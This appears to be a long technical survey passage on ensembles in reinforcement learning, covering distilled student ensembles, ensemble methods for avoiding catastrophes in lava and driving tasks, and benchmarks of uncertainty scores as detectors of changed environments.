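The teacher in the distillation experiment was a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go on 200 layouts for 8 million steps. It scored 0.92 on those layouts and 0.74 on 200 new ones. The only reward is 1 for reaching the goal, so these scores are roughly the fractions of layouts it solved.

Weltevrede and colleagues distilled it on three datasets of 500,000 states each:

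- **Teacher** has the states that the teacher visits from the normal starting points.
- **Explore-Go** has the states that the teacher visits after up to 50 steps of exploration.
- **Mixed** is half Teacher data and half states that the exploration policy visits.

Averaging ten students beat using a single student on all three datasets, and students trained on the two more varied datasets clearly beat those trained on the Teacher dataset. On new layouts, the teacher scored 0.74, a single student trained on the Mixed data scored 0.72, and the average of ten scored 0.84, so the improvement here came from averaging, not from copying alone. The average of ten students trained on Explore-Go data also did significantly better than the teacher.

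The weakness of the Teacher dataset fits other findings. In *Proximal Policy Distillation* (2024), students trained only on the teacher's trajectories soon appeared to match the teacher on those trajectories, but when they acted for themselves, they did worse than students trained in two other ways. A student's small mistakes can take it to states the teacher never visited, where it has no example to follow. A robot air hockey project, *Linear Recurrent Memory Suffices to Distil a World-Model Policy* (2026), addresses this by letting the students play and having the teacher label the states they reach. Final training combines 20,000 of these episodes with 20,000 of the teacher's own.

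Behaviour cloning shows how much the labels matter. When trained on the same Mixed states, a single cloned student scored 0.15 on new layouts and an ensemble of ten scored 0.20. Half of their labels were moves made by the exploration policy, which earns no reward, whereas the distilled students were given the teacher's probabilities for every state. The ensemble of clones still scored 0.91 on the training layouts, so the poor labels had little visible effect there.

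### The cost of copies

All the students learn from the same dataset, so the number of environment steps doesn't grow with the size of the ensemble. Collecting the Explore-Go data adds about a million steps, or about 12%, to the teacher's 8 million. Half of these are exploration steps that the students aren't trained on. Collecting the Mixed data adds only 500,000 steps, or about 6%.

Training the teacher took about two hours on a desktop computer, and each distillation took about ten minutes. At those rates, the two ways of getting ten networks compare as follows:

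| | Environment steps | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Ten agents trained separately | 80 million | 20 hours |
| One teacher and ten students | 9 million | under 4 hours |

The saving is larger where experience is hard to collect, as with a physical robot. There is no saving when the agent acts, because either ensemble has to run ten networks at every step. Weltevrede and colleagues didn't train the ten separate agents, so their experiments don't show whether the distilled ensemble performs worse, and by how much.

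### What disagreement among copies can measure

Weltevrede and colleagues use the students only for their average. The students' disagreement could also serve as a warning without extra training or inference, but the theory behind the bound suggests that it would catch only a narrow range of problems.

For infinitely wide networks, the students' outputs in any given state follow a bell curve. The centre of the curve depends on the teacher's labels, but its width depends only on the network design, the random starting weights, the length of training and which states the dataset contains. If a teacher that always walked away from the goal labelled the same states, its students would disagree exactly as much as the students of a perfect teacher. After full training, the students would agree on every state in the dataset, however bad the labels were.

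Low disagreement among copies is therefore a sign that a state resembles the recorded ones, but it does not measure how well the teacher acted there. In Four Rooms, the ten-student ensembles scored 0.92 on the training layouts for all three datasets, the same as the teacher, so averaging did not make up for the teacher's failures. If the students fail in the same layouts as the teacher, they probably agree with each other when they do.

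As in any ensemble, disagreement also doesn't measure errors that the members share. In the torque example, disagreement would be 0.4, which doesn't include the distance from 1.5 to the correct value of 2. Both scatter and shared error tend to be small near the recorded states and can grow further away, so disagreement may still be a rough sign of large errors, but nobody has shown how reliable it is for distilled policies.

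Separately trained agents have more ways to differ than copies of one agent, because each gathers its own experience and may fail in different levels. Their disagreement can expose a mistake that only some of them make, while ten copies of one agent would all learn that agent's mistake. But separate networks are not enough if they all learn from the same signal. In *Can K Heads Explore Better Than One in Online Reinforcement Learning?*, Jha, Kar and colleagues describe generative policies that collapse into one because they learn from a shared value network, which gives each policy the same average update.

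Copies might disagree even where their teacher is confident. The agent that preferred the yellow gem to the red line was trained in mazes where following colour and following shape both worked. It learned to follow colour, but some copies distilled on those mazes might follow shape. If all of them did, they would agree with one another but not with their teacher.

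## Avoiding catastrophes in new levels: votes, warnings and cautious planning

An agent that gets lost in Maze only wastes time, but one that steps into lava can't try again. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a limited number of levels containing lava and counted how often they stepped into it in new levels. This early experiment used small networks and simple games, but it compared several ways of using an ensemble to avoid the lava.

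The agent encounters that danger many times in training, where mistakes are harmless, and then has to recognize it somewhere else. In a post about the project, OATML (2019), an Oxford machine learning group, compares this to knowing that a hot oven is dangerous even in an unfamiliar room.

### Lava in a small grid

Each level is a 5 by 5 grid with walls, one lava square and one goal square. The agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 1 for entering the lava, and either ends the episode. If the agent reaches neither within 50 steps, the episode ends with a score of 0. The researchers treat running out of time as an acceptable failure and entering the lava as an unacceptable one. In the easier version of the task, the agent sees the whole grid. In the harder version, it sees only a 3 by 3 window and uncovers the map as it moves.

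The basic agent is a DQN. The researchers compared it with agents that choose their actions in other ways:

- The averaging agent has nine independently trained DQNs. It averages their Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest average.
- The voting agent has nine DQNs too, but it takes the action that most of them rank first.
- The blocking agent has one DQN and a separate classifier that predicts whether an action will lead straight into lava. If the predicted probability for the agent's preferred action is above 50%, the agent tries its next-best action. If the classifier blocks every action, the episode ends.

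They also tested one agent that combined averaging with blocking and another that used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

The blocking classifier learns from the agent's past actions, each labeled by whether a catastrophe followed. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had earlier combined human oversight with a supervised learner to prevent catastrophes during training, because keeping a person ready to step in at all times is too expensive. Kenton and colleagues didn't need a person because their simulator records every fall into lava.

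### Why averaging and voting can differ

In one new level, one of the nine networks gave the highest value to moving left, which led into the lava. An agent following that network alone would have entered the lava, but an agent following the average of all nine avoided it.

Voting would usually avoid such a mistake as well, but the two rules can part ways. In the made-up cases below, "left" leads into lava and all nine networks value "right" at 0.3:

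| Values for "left" | Average for "left" | Averaging chooses | Voting chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight at −0.8, one at 0.9 | −0.61 | Right | Right, 8 to 1 |
| Five at 0.4, four at −0.9 | −0.18 | Right | Left, 5 to 4 |
| Eight at 0.2, one at 1.3 | 0.32 | Left | Right, 8 to 1 |

In the second case, the average reflects how bad an outcome the four networks predict, while the vote counts only how many of them there are. Averaging would also have helped in the earlier example where 99 of 100 policies vote to switch, because the one large predicted loss would outweigh the 99 small gains. Averaging works badly in the third case, where one network's absurdly high estimate outweighs eight sensible ones. No level is worth more than 1 point, but a network can still predict 1.3 in a state it has never seen.

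### Fewer catastrophes, but not zero

The researchers trained agents on between 1 and 1,000 levels. The basic DQN stepped into lava in some new levels even after it had learned to play 1,000 training levels almost perfectly. Most of the other agents did so less often, even with very few training levels, but none of the methods eliminated catastrophes.

No agent solved every new level either, and failures often ended in lava instead of a timeout. Catastrophe rates were fairly low in absolute terms. For the harder version, the axis of the main catastrophe chart runs from 0 to 9% of new levels, and the axis of the chart of solved levels runs from 25% to 75%.

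Seeing the whole grid helped agents solve more levels but hardly changed how often they hit lava. This makes sense if the small window already shows the squares next to the agent, which are all it needs to see to avoid stepping into lava.

Blocking reduced catastrophes compared with the basic DQN, but with more than 100 training levels it also reduced the number of levels solved. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the classifier was too cautious and stopped some episodes that would have succeeded. They consider this a good trade-off where avoiding catastrophes matters more than success. Stopping is harmless in a grid, but a car on a motorway may have no equally safe option.

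### A jump that takes five steps to fail

The next experiment used a simplified version of CoinRun, a platform game in which an agent runs and jumps past lava to reach a coin. The researchers trained five PPO agents on sets of 10 to 200 levels. This time, combining the agents' policies did not significantly reduce catastrophes.

One explanation is the delay between a mistake and its result. OATML notes that a jump can take about five steps to land in lava, and the agent can't change where it lands while it is in the air. The fatal decision is therefore the one to jump, which the agent may make while still some distance from the lava, whereas in the grid the fatal decision is always the last one.

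The blocking classifier has the same difficulty. Kenton and colleagues point out that it blocks only actions taken just before the danger, not earlier ones that make a catastrophe inevitable many steps later. Before the jump it would detect no immediate danger, and in mid-air no safe action would be left.

OATML also suspects that combining policies makes the agent's behaviour less coherent over time. Suppose one policy would run and leap over a lava pit, while another would stop at the edge and wait. Either plan is safe if the agent sticks to it. An agent that follows the first plan for three steps and the second for one may lose its speed just before the leap and land in the lava. This can't happen in the grid, where the agent has no momentum.

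The researchers did not separate these two explanations. Letting a single agent from the ensemble control each whole jump could do so, because it would remove the incoherence but leave the delay.

### A warning from the spread of values

The ensemble was more useful for predicting catastrophes than for avoiding them. PPO trains a value function alongside the policy, so five agents give five estimates of the return to expect from the current state. The researchers combined these into a warning score:

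U = α · mean + β · standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated over the five estimates, and the user chooses the weights α and β. For a high score to mean danger, α must be negative, because a low expected return is a bad sign, and β must be positive.

As an example, suppose that a coin is worth 10 points, with α = −1 and β = 1. Two states have the same mean value but a different spread:

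| State | Five value estimates | Mean | Standard deviation | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar platform | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 | −5 |
| Unfamiliar ledge | 9, 9, 5, 1, 1 | 5 | 3.6 | −1.4 |

With the alarm set at −3, only the ledge triggers it. A score based on the mean alone would not distinguish the two states. Five estimates of 2 would also trigger the alarm, with a score of −2, because all the agents expect a poor result. Five estimates of 9 just before a fall would give a score of −9, which would not trigger the alarm.

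The researchers ran the ensemble once through each of 1,000 new levels and used ROC curves and AUROC to measure how well U predicted a catastrophe within the next step or the next ten. Adding the standard deviation clearly improved one-step predictions for agents trained on 10 levels when the agent followed the ensemble's average. It helped less with ten-step predictions, and even less for agents trained on 200 levels. Catastrophes within one step were much easier to predict than those within ten, whichever score the researchers used.

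This is close to the opposite of what a user needs. If the agent is about to land in lava, a warning one step ahead comes when it is already in the air and even a person taking over can't save it. Such a warning is useful only for dangers the agent can still steer away from. Preventing a bad jump requires a warning about five steps ahead, but the spread of the estimates added less over longer windows.

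Agents trained on 200 levels were probably far from reliable. OpenAI's *The generalization challenge* found that CoinRun agents overfit substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still overfit somewhat with 16,000, though the simplified game may need fewer. The result for 200 levels therefore suggests that the standard deviation may lose much of its value as a warning well before the agents become safe. One possible reason is that value functions trained on more levels become more alike, even in states where they are wrong.

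### Planning for the bad case

A planner can consider where a jump will land before the agent jumps, because it simulates whole sequences of actions before choosing the first action. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (Zhang, Cheung and colleagues, 2020) presents such a planner, called CARL. Its ensemble consists of dynamics models, which predict the next state instead of the value of an action.

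One of their tasks, Duckietown, is a driving simulator in which a car has to turn right at a corner without touching the edge of the road. The context is the width of the car. The agent observes its position, speed and steering angle, but not its width. It trains on cars of various widths and then has to drive a wider one. At each step, the planner does the following:

1. It proposes 400 sequences of 25 actions.
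2. It simulates each sequence many times with the ensemble, drawing each next state at random from the models' predictions.
3. It scores each sequence from the simulated outcomes.
4. It keeps the 40 best sequences, proposes new ones like them, and repeats the search.
5. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again from the new state.

An ordinary planner of this type scores a sequence by its average predicted return. CARL trains in the ordinary way and changes the score only when it enters the new environment. The researchers tested two cautious scores. The first, which they call CARL (Reward), averages only the worst half of the predicted returns. The second, CARL (State), subtracts a penalty:

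average return − λ · Σ (share of models that predict a catastrophe)

The sum runs over the steps of the plan. A model counts as predicting a catastrophe if it gives one a probability above 50%.

Suppose four simulations of a tight turn return 80, 80, 80 and −60, and four simulations of a wide turn all return 40. The tight turn has the higher average, 45 against 40, so an ordinary planner takes it. The worst half of the tight turn's outcomes averages only 10, so CARL (Reward) takes the wide turn.

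CARL (State) is stricter. Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10,000 times the number of models, so in their formula a single model's warning about a single step lowers a plan's score by 10,000 points. Reaching the goal in Duckietown adds only 100. One warning is therefore enough, in effect, to rule out a plan, as long as the planner can find another with no warnings. But CARL (State) needs training environments that label which states are catastrophic, whereas CARL (Reward) needs only the rewards.

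### Longer poles, wider cars, larger balls

The researchers tested CARL on values well outside the training range in two tasks and slightly outside it in a third. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. In Baoding, a simulated robot hand rotates two balls in its palm.

| Task | Hidden property | Training range | Largest value tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Length of the pole | 0.4 to 0.8 | 2.5 |
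| Duckietown | Width of the car | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Baoding | Size of the balls | 0.026 to 0.027 | 0.029 |

The agent keeps training its models on what happens in the new environment, for 10 episodes in most tasks, so this is not zero-shot transfer. The early results are the closest to a zero-shot test. In the first episode at the largest value, CARL (State) earned more reward than the ordinary planner in all three tasks.

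In Duckietown, CARL (State) was the only method that made the turn with the widest car. The others hit the edge of the road in nearly every episode, while CARL (State) hit it much less often and improved with practice. In Baoding, it dropped the balls less often than the ordinary planner at every size and earned more at five of the six sizes. In CartPole, nearly every method failed in every episode with poles of 1.5 or longer, but CARL (State) kept the pole up for longer. Its caution made it do slightly worse than the ordinary planner in CartPole and Duckietown when the new environment lay within the training range.

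CARL (Reward) was less dependable. In Baoding, it dropped the balls more often than the ordinary planner at every size. In a fourth task, a simulated running robot had lost the use of its front foot. CARL (Reward) earned about 750 on this task, compared with nearly 1,200 for the ordinary planner and about 1,400 for CARL (State). Zhang and colleagues conclude that pessimism about rewards was not enough to keep the robot's head off the ground. Labelling catastrophic states therefore seems to matter at least as much as attention to bad outcomes.

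The clearest evidence for the effect of caution comes from a comparison in which the two planners used the same models, started from the same moment and differed only in their scoring rule. In Duckietown, the ordinary planner clipped the corner. The cautious one drove more slowly and took a wider turn, and in some cases it swung very wide, backed up and then finished the turn.

### What the spread of predictions contains

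Part of the uncertainty about a new car would remain however long the agent trained before the test, although Zhang and colleagues describe the ensemble's uncertainty as epistemic. The training data contain cars of many widths, and the models don't receive the width as an input. With unlimited data from those cars, every model would learn the same range of possible outcomes. Only driving the new car can narrow that range, so CARL keeps training during the test.

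No model in the ensemble was trained on cars wider than 0.10, so even the most pessimistic model was likely to underestimate the danger at a width of 0.20. Caution still helped because leaving room for the widest car seen in training also leaves some of the room that an even wider car needs. If the new car had instead been slow to respond to steering, planning with models trained only on varying widths might not have left the right kind of margin.

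*RACER* (2024) takes a similarly pessimistic approach without a planner. It trains an ensemble of value distributions, much like EDE's, and the agent learns to maximize the conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst fraction of predicted outcomes.

EDE instead favors actions whose predictions disagree. In the earlier example with two heads, it gives a bonus of 3 to the unfamiliar action, whose predictions are 2, 2, 8 and 8. A pessimistic agent that averages only the worst half of these predictions would value the action at 2, which is 3 below the overall average of 5, and would prefer a familiar action that reliably returns 4. EDE's bonus is reasonable in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm, and pessimism is reasonable where mistakes are harmful.

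### Average, veto, warn or plan

The rules can recommend different actions from the same predictions. Suppose eight of nine value networks value a shortcut past some lava at 0.9, while the ninth predicts that the agent will fall in and values it at −1. All nine value a safe detour at 0.6. The shortcut averages 0.69 and wins the vote 8 to 1, so an averaging agent and a voting agent both take it. An agent that averages only the worst third of the predictions values the shortcut at 0.27 and takes the detour. The blocking agent's choice would depend on its classifier, which might or might not flag the shortcut as dangerous. A warning would leave the decision to a person.

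Taking the shortcut is a mistake only if falling into lava is much worse than reaching the goal is good. The rewards in the grid make the two equal in size, although Kenton and colleagues regard catastrophes as unacceptable. If the penalty for lava were 100 points and the one dissenting network predicted −100, the shortcut would average −10.3 and the averaging agent would also take the detour. The vote would still be 8 to 1 for the shortcut. Rewards that reflect how bad a catastrophe is can therefore make averaging cautious, but not voting. The huge penalty in CARL (State) has much the same effect as such rewards.

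The rules also differ in how early they can act. The blocking classifier doesn't cover the five steps between take-off and landing, but CARL's 25-step plans would, if its models predicted the landing correctly. Zhang and colleagues tested CARL on tasks described by a few measurements, such as position and speed. Predicting a new CoinRun level from images would be harder, and simulating hundreds of plans before every move takes far more computation than averaging the outputs of nine small networks.

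More caution can also make an agent less safe. Zhang and colleagues varied the probability threshold at which a model counts as predicting a catastrophe. Raising it from 50% to 75% led to the most collisions with wide cars, as expected. But lowering it to 25% also made the results in Duckietown significantly worse. The agent avoided the edge on its right so strongly that it often did not turn at all, and it sometimes hit other edges of the road that it had not encountered in training.

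## Tests of uncertainty scores as detectors of unfamiliar environments

An agent that detects it has left its training environment can stop or hand over control instead of planning around dangers it can't predict. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that parks at the side of the road. To do this, the car needs a score that rises when its surroundings become unfamiliar.

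Researchers have tested several uncertainty scores, with conflicting results. Ensembles performed best in some comparisons and no better than chance in others. The results depend largely on how the researchers changed the environment and whether the agents had learned their task properly.

### Changed observations and changed physics

In a typical test, researchers train an agent in one environment and then let it act both there and in an altered version. A detector scores each step or short window of steps, and AUROC measures how reliably the altered version gets higher scores. Some researchers introduce the change partway through an episode to measure the delay before the alarm as well. An alarm usually counts as correct whenever the environment has changed, whether or not the agent fails. In the lava experiments, by contrast, Kenton and colleagues wanted their warning score to predict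 catastrophes.

Nasvytis and colleagues distinguish sensory anomalies, which affect only what the agent observes (such as dirt on a camera lens), from semantic anomalies, which affect how the world works (such as stronger gravity). A held-out Procgen level involves neither, since it obeys the same rules as the training levels and comes from the same generator.

The detectors use these scores:

- Dropout runs one network several times with different random parts switched off and measures how much the outputs vary. DropConnect does the same but switches off individual connections.
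- An independent ensemble measures disagreement between separately initialized networks.
- A bootstrapped ensemble has several heads on one shared network, and each head learns from its own random share of the data. Some versions add the output of a fixed, untrained network to each head. The heads learn to compensate for this addition in familiar states, but elsewhere it helps keep them apart.
- A deep kernel model compresses each state to a few numbers and compares them with learned reference points. Its uncertainty grows with the distance from those points.
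- An evidential network estimates how densely the training data cover a state and treats this density as a number of observations.
- A dynamics model predicts the next state, and the score is the size of its error.

The evidential network blends its prediction with a deliberately vague default. If the default counts as one observation and the prediction for a common state counts as 99, the prediction gets 99% of the weight. In an unfamiliar state, the prediction might count as only 0.1 observations. The default then gets 91% of the weight, so uncertainty is high whatever the network predicts.

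### Swapping the start and the goal

In *Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues tested value uncertainty in a two-room grid they had developed from a 2019 design. During training, the agent started on the left and the goal was on the right. Over seven altered versions, the researchers moved the starting area right and the goal area left, one column at a time, until the two had swapped sides. In a second task, a rocket had to land on a pad that they moved in five stages from the upper left towards the lower right.

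One study compared dropout with bootstrapped ensembles of ten heads. The detector raised an alarm when uncertainty exceeded its training average by more than one standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, this rule would wrongly flag about 16% of familiar steps.

The bootstrapped ensembles detected larger changes more reliably, while dropout's results were erratic and had no clear relation to the size of the change. The best result was an F1 score of 0.903, for heads with fixed random networks on the most altered landing task. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of new steps that the detector catches. It isn't comparable to AUROC, since a detector that flags everything has an F1 score of 0.67 when half the steps are new.

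Small changes were hard to detect partly because of the labels. Every step in the first altered grid was labeled as new, but 64% of the possible combinations of starting column and goal column there also occur in training. No detector could separate episodes with those combinations from familiar ones.

With bootstrapped heads, uncertainty was also higher where the agent earned less reward. This matters more to a user than the F1 score because it suggests that uncertainty can help predict failure.

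### A narrow win for ensembles

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021), in *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used three standard tasks. They altered the physics of CartPole and of Pendulum, where the agent swings up a pole and balances it, and they corrupted the images in the video game Pong. They then kept only the altered versions in which the trained agent failed. These are the best AUROC scores for each method:

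| Task | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.780 | 0.992 | 0.993 |
| Pendulum | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.619 |
| Pong | not tested | 0.828 | 0.910 |

The researchers conclude that ensembles detect changes best overall and vary least between trials. The lead is small on CartPole. When the pole was four times its usual length, the ensemble averaged 0.883 over five trials and DropConnect 0.880. On Pong, the ensemble was far better at detecting motion blur but worse than DropConnect at detecting the milder levels of random noise. The ensemble came last on Pendulum. The agents for that task used a different learning algorithm, which the researchers suspect made detection harder.

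### Four requirements for a good estimate

Charpentier and colleagues set out what uncertainty estimates should do both during training and afterwards:

1. Epistemic uncertainty about an environment should fall as the agent trains there.
2. During training, an agent that samples its actions from its epistemic uncertainty should learn faster than one that samples from its aleatoric uncertainty.
3. After training, epistemic uncertainty should be higher in environments very different from the training environment.
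4. After training, sampling from epistemic uncertainty should also earn more reward in changed environments than sampling from aleatoric uncertainty.

With an ensemble, sampling from epistemic uncertainty means picking one member at random and taking the action it values most. Sampling from aleatoric uncertainty means drawing a return for each action from its predicted distribution and taking the action with the highest draw.

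Researchers added dropout, ensembles, deep kernel models and evidential networks to DQN agents and tested them on CartPole, a rocket landing task and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part arm. Only the evidential network met the first requirement, because the uncertainty of the other three rose or failed to settle during training. The three methods that separate the two kinds of uncertainty (dropout, ensembles and the evidential network) all met the second and fourth requirements.

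For the third requirement, the researchers replaced every observation with random noise. The deep kernel models and evidential networks detected this very well, while dropout and ensembles did poorly. Noise is easy to detect for methods that measure distance or density directly, but nothing in an ensemble's design forces its members' outputs to differ on it. In milder tests, the deep kernel and evidential scores also rose when the researchers disturbed the observations. Disturbed actions were the hardest for every method to detect.

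An ensemble can also detect unfamiliar environments poorly because its members perform the task poorly. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, trained ensembles of four PPO networks on shared experience. This suits PPO poorly because the algorithm needs to learn from its own recent behaviour. With Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the ensemble earned 989 points and an ordinary PPO agent earned 5,190. The disagreement between the ensemble's value estimates had an AUROC of 0.17, meaning it was usually higher on familiar steps than on new ones. With a two-legged walker, the AUROC was 0.97, but only because the ensemble had collapsed to such a narrow range of behaviour that almost anything else stood out.

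The test on four Atari games most closely resembles the problem of held-out levels. Its new images came from recordings of advanced stages that the agents had never reached. Disagreement among the ensemble's value estimates had an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.59. Masksembles, a method that trains a fixed set of overlapping subnetworks, scored between 0.58 and 0.82. The Atari ensembles also played badly, so their low AUROCs are weak evidence against ensembles of competent agents.

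### When several actions are equally good

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation with Overlapping Alternative Predictions* (Eilers, Roza and Roscher, 2022) describes how a familiar state can look uncertain when different actions are equally good. If the goal is three squares up and three to the right, for example, going up first is as good as going right first, so ten well-trained networks may split five to five. In a Maze level, ExpGen would respond to this tie by exploring, because neither direction has the six votes ExpGen requires.

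Their score counts the votes for each action and takes the variance of the counts. A high variance means that the votes are concentrated on a few actions. With ten made-up votes:

| Situation | Up, right, down, left | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One clear best action | 10, 0, 0, 0 | 18.75 |
| Familiar tie | 5, 5, 0, 0 | 6.25 |
| The same tie beside an unknown obstacle | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1.25 |

A detector that flags every state with variance below 7 would flag the familiar tie. The researchers therefore compare each state with a counterpart in which an obstacle from training replaces the unknown one, and subtract the actual state's variance from the counterpart's. The difference is 5 beside the unknown obstacle and 0 at a tie elsewhere, so the detector can avoid flagging ordinary ties.

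Eilers, Burton and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, measured the effect in a grid of 10 by 10 squares. They averaged over all positions of the agent and the unknown obstacle and assumed that the agent would take a safe route after any alarm:

| | Undetected collisions | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 4.16% | none |
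| Vote variance | 0.39% | 11.5% |
| Vote variance minus its familiar counterpart | 0.25% | 11.2% |

Most of the benefit comes from having a detector at all, and the subtraction then removes about a third of the remaining collisions. But the unfamiliar object must be identified before the method can swap it for a familiar one. In the experiment, the researchers identified it. An agent in a new environment would have to do this itself, which is most of the problem the detector is meant to solve.

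Value estimates avoid much of this difficulty. If ten networks all value "up" and "right" at about 0.9, tiny differences can split their votes, but their value estimates are still close. The problem is worse for scores that use action probabilities. Bykovets and colleagues point out that a low probability for the preferred action may only mean that another action is just as good. In their Atari tests, scores based on the highest action probability or on entropy had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.53, about as good as guessing.

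### When the physics changes

Policies and value functions can also miss a real change. Suppose gravity doubles while an agent is balancing a pole. The pole's position and speed may still be ordinary, so every network receives familiar inputs and recommends the usual action. The change shows in the next transition, when the pole falls faster than it would under normal gravity.

A detector can predict each next state and measure the prediction error. PEDM does this with an ensemble of dynamics models. Nasvytis and colleagues treat PEDM as the best earlier detector but argue that it will miss changes that persist from step to step. If dirt makes a position sensor read 0.5 too high, the current and next readings are both 0.5 too high, so the change between them looks normal.

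To test this, they added noise that depends on its own past values. In the simplest version,

noise now = 0.95 × previous noise + a new random amount

This noise changes about 4.5 times less from one step to the next than independent noise of the same overall size, so a detector that examines single steps has much smaller changes to detect.

Their own detector, DEXTER, examines a window of recent states. For each measured quantity, such as the angle of the pole, it computes hundreds of statistics, including the number of peaks and how strongly the readings depend on earlier ones. An isolation forest then scores the window by splitting the data at random. The score is high if only a few splits are needed to separate the window from the rest. DEXTER averages the scores over all the quantities.

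A second version, DEXTER+C, adds up evidence over time. For example, if a change raises the score from its usual 0.40 to 0.50, an alarm set at 0.70 would never sound. But a detector that adds up each step's excess over 0.45 would accumulate 0.05 per step, or 0.5 after ten steps. Nasvytis and colleagues report that this version needed significantly fewer steps to detect a change.

### Two statistics instead of 794

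DEXTER computes 794 statistics for each quantity. Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, reduced these to two. One is the average of the last ten readings. The other measures how similar the latest reading is to the nine before it:

similarity = 1.5 · exp(−d/σ²)

where d is the sum of the squared differences between the latest reading and each earlier one, and σ sets the sensitivity. Ten readings of 2 have an average of 2 and a similarity of 1.5. Readings that alternate between 1 and 3 also average 2, but with σ² = 20 their similarity is only 0.55. The average reveals a lasting shift, and the similarity reveals a change in how the readings move.

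DEEDEE trained in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. These AUROC scores show how much the ranking depends on the change. Reacher is a simulated arm that has to touch a target:

| Change | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, light sensor noise | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Reacher, strong sensor noise | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Reacher, small offset in every action | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
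| Reacher, large offset in every action | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Reacher, strong outside force | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The sensor noise in this table depends on its value one step earlier. Aljaafari and colleagues write that DEEDEE beat PEDM in all 12 tests with sensor noise, but the second row of the table is an exception. PEDM also had AUROCs of 0.95 to 0.99 on four of the five large changes to how the Reacher arm moves. On the fifth, a change in the arm's mass, it scored only 0.56, compared with 0.88 for DEXTER. A user who doesn't know what kind of change to expect might therefore want both kinds of detector.

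Light noise is defined as noise that lowers the agent's return by only 1%. DEEDEE's 0.90 on CartPole is a good result for a novelty test, but stopping the agent in light noise would lose far more return than letting it continue.

### A guarantee and its assumptions

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, try to cover both rare states and changed dynamics. Their detector has five networks that learn to compress and reconstruct each next state, given the current one. A reconstruction error is high if the transition was rare in training. They tested it in 2,000 episodes per task, half of them in the unaltered environment:

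| AUROC | Rocket landing | Ant | Pendulum | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare states: value uncertainty | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.823 | 0.755 |
| Rare states: new detector | 0.852 | 0.936 | 0.797 | 0.771 |
| Changed physics: value uncertainty | 0.583 | 0.376 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| Changed physics: PEDM | 0.632 | 0.853 | 0.700 | 0.647 |
| Changed physics: DEXTER | 0.581 | 0.512 | 0.579 | 0.633 |
| Changed physics: new detector | 0.714 | 0.860 | 0.696 | 0.737 |

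Value uncertainty worked well for rare states but much worse for changed physics, as the doubled-gravity example suggests. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ensembles because the value uncertainty comes from the dropout version of the method, which Sedlmeier and colleagues had found unreliable.

The guarantee uses conformal prediction, which sets a threshold by ranking scores from a calibration set. Prashant and colleagues collect reconstruction errors in the training environment and set the threshold at the error that a chosen share δ of them fall below. The detector raises an alarm if all five networks have errors at or above the threshold. The researchers state that this catches at least 1 − δ of new transitions.

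That conclusion holds only if reconstruction errors in environments the detector has never seen are at least as large as in training, which the calibration data can't confirm. Even then, the 95% rate for δ = 0.05 applies to each network separately. Since all five networks have to exceed the threshold together, the guaranteed rate drops to 75%.

False alarms are a bigger problem. With δ = 0.05, the threshold is so low that one network alone would flag 95% of familiar transitions, and five networks with independent errors would still flag 77%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, and they use several networks partly to reduce it. A larger δ would produce fewer false alarms but would remove most of the guarantee.

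### Is epistemic uncertainty a measure of novelty?

Li and colleagues consider epistemic uncertainty the wrong measure of novelty because it shrinks with more training data. An agent trained on unlimited mazes could be certain about every maze, but a picture from a racing game would still be new to it.

In their three-class experiment, they trained only one linear layer on top of a fixed image network. More training images reduced the uncertainty about that layer's weights, so the detector came to perform like a single classifier with no estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

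Detectors that model the familiar data directly have a related problem, which is that a better model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues show this with examples like the following. Suppose familiar readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and new readings follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar readings scores each reading by its distance from 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A bad model centred far below 0 gives higher scores to higher readings, and its AUROC is 0.92. The same could happen with a dynamics model.

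The best reply is that enough data determine a linear layer's output for every input, including strange ones, because the layer has few weights, but a large network can fit unlimited training data perfectly and still behave in many different ways on other inputs. In the mazes with the yellow line, uncertainty about whether to follow colour or shape should therefore remain however long training lasts. In the two-room grid, the gap in uncertainty between the training layout and the swapped layout widened over 10,000 episodes of training with bootstrapped heads, which is the opposite of what Li and colleagues found with their linear layer.

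Uncertainty about what to do is often more useful to an agent than novelty. Charpentier and colleagues note that no agent can do well in every environment and conclude that uncertainty should be higher where the agent fails to generalize. Li and colleagues also want researchers to choose between detecting a change and handling it. When they trained image classifiers to be uncertain about unusual pictures, accuracy on mildly altered pictures fell by more than 10%.

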